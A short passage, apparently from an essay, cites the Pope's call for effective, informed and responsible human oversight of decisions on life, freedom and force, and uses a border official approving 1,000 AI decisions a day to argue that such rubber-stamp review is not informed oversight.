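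The Pope said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that those about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight that is "effective, informed and responsible". If a border official has to approve 1,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than 29 seconds for each. She can still reject any of them, but she doesn't have time to find out which ones she should reject, so her oversight isn't informed.
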